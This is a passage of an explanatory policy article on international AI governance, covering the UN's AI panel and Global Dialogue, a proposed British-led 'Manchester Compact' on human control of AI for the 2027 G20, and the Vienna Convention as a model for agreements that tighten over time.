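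The panel's influence will depend on whether governments trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that such bodies need both scientific independence and political support, and decline when they lose the balance between the two. A panel that avoided offending governments, including those of the United States and China, would be of little use.

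The UN arrangement can be revised early. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its chairs must first seek agreement among governments on priorities. Their conclusions feed into the September review, when the General Assembly can change the terms of both bodies. The review may change little, because governments still disagree about what institutions they want.

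### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and hopes to conclude the agreement then. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what the Manchester Compact should secure:

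- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments have yet to turn these aims into duties. The most concrete part is a plan for the UK AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that have no testers of their own. But those governments would also miss the same problems the institute misses, unless the standards allowed different tests.

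The G20 has no permanent staff and cannot enforce what its members agree to. It works by consensus, so one government can weaken a text. The American position at the UN makes strong wording on outside checks unlikely, and in 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to put international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the talks drag on or produce an agreement that requires nothing of anyone, Britain will have delayed its own rules for little in return. This would be a small example of an ineffective international effort blocking a better national one. Britain could avoid this by passing a law now and revising it if the Compact requires something different.

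A weak agreement can become stronger over time. Two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which did not limit any chemical. It committed them to share research and to keep meeting, and it set out how they could add binding protocols later. The Manchester Compact could do the same with a fixed date for its first review, a shared system for reporting incidents and a procedure for turning a principle into a rule.
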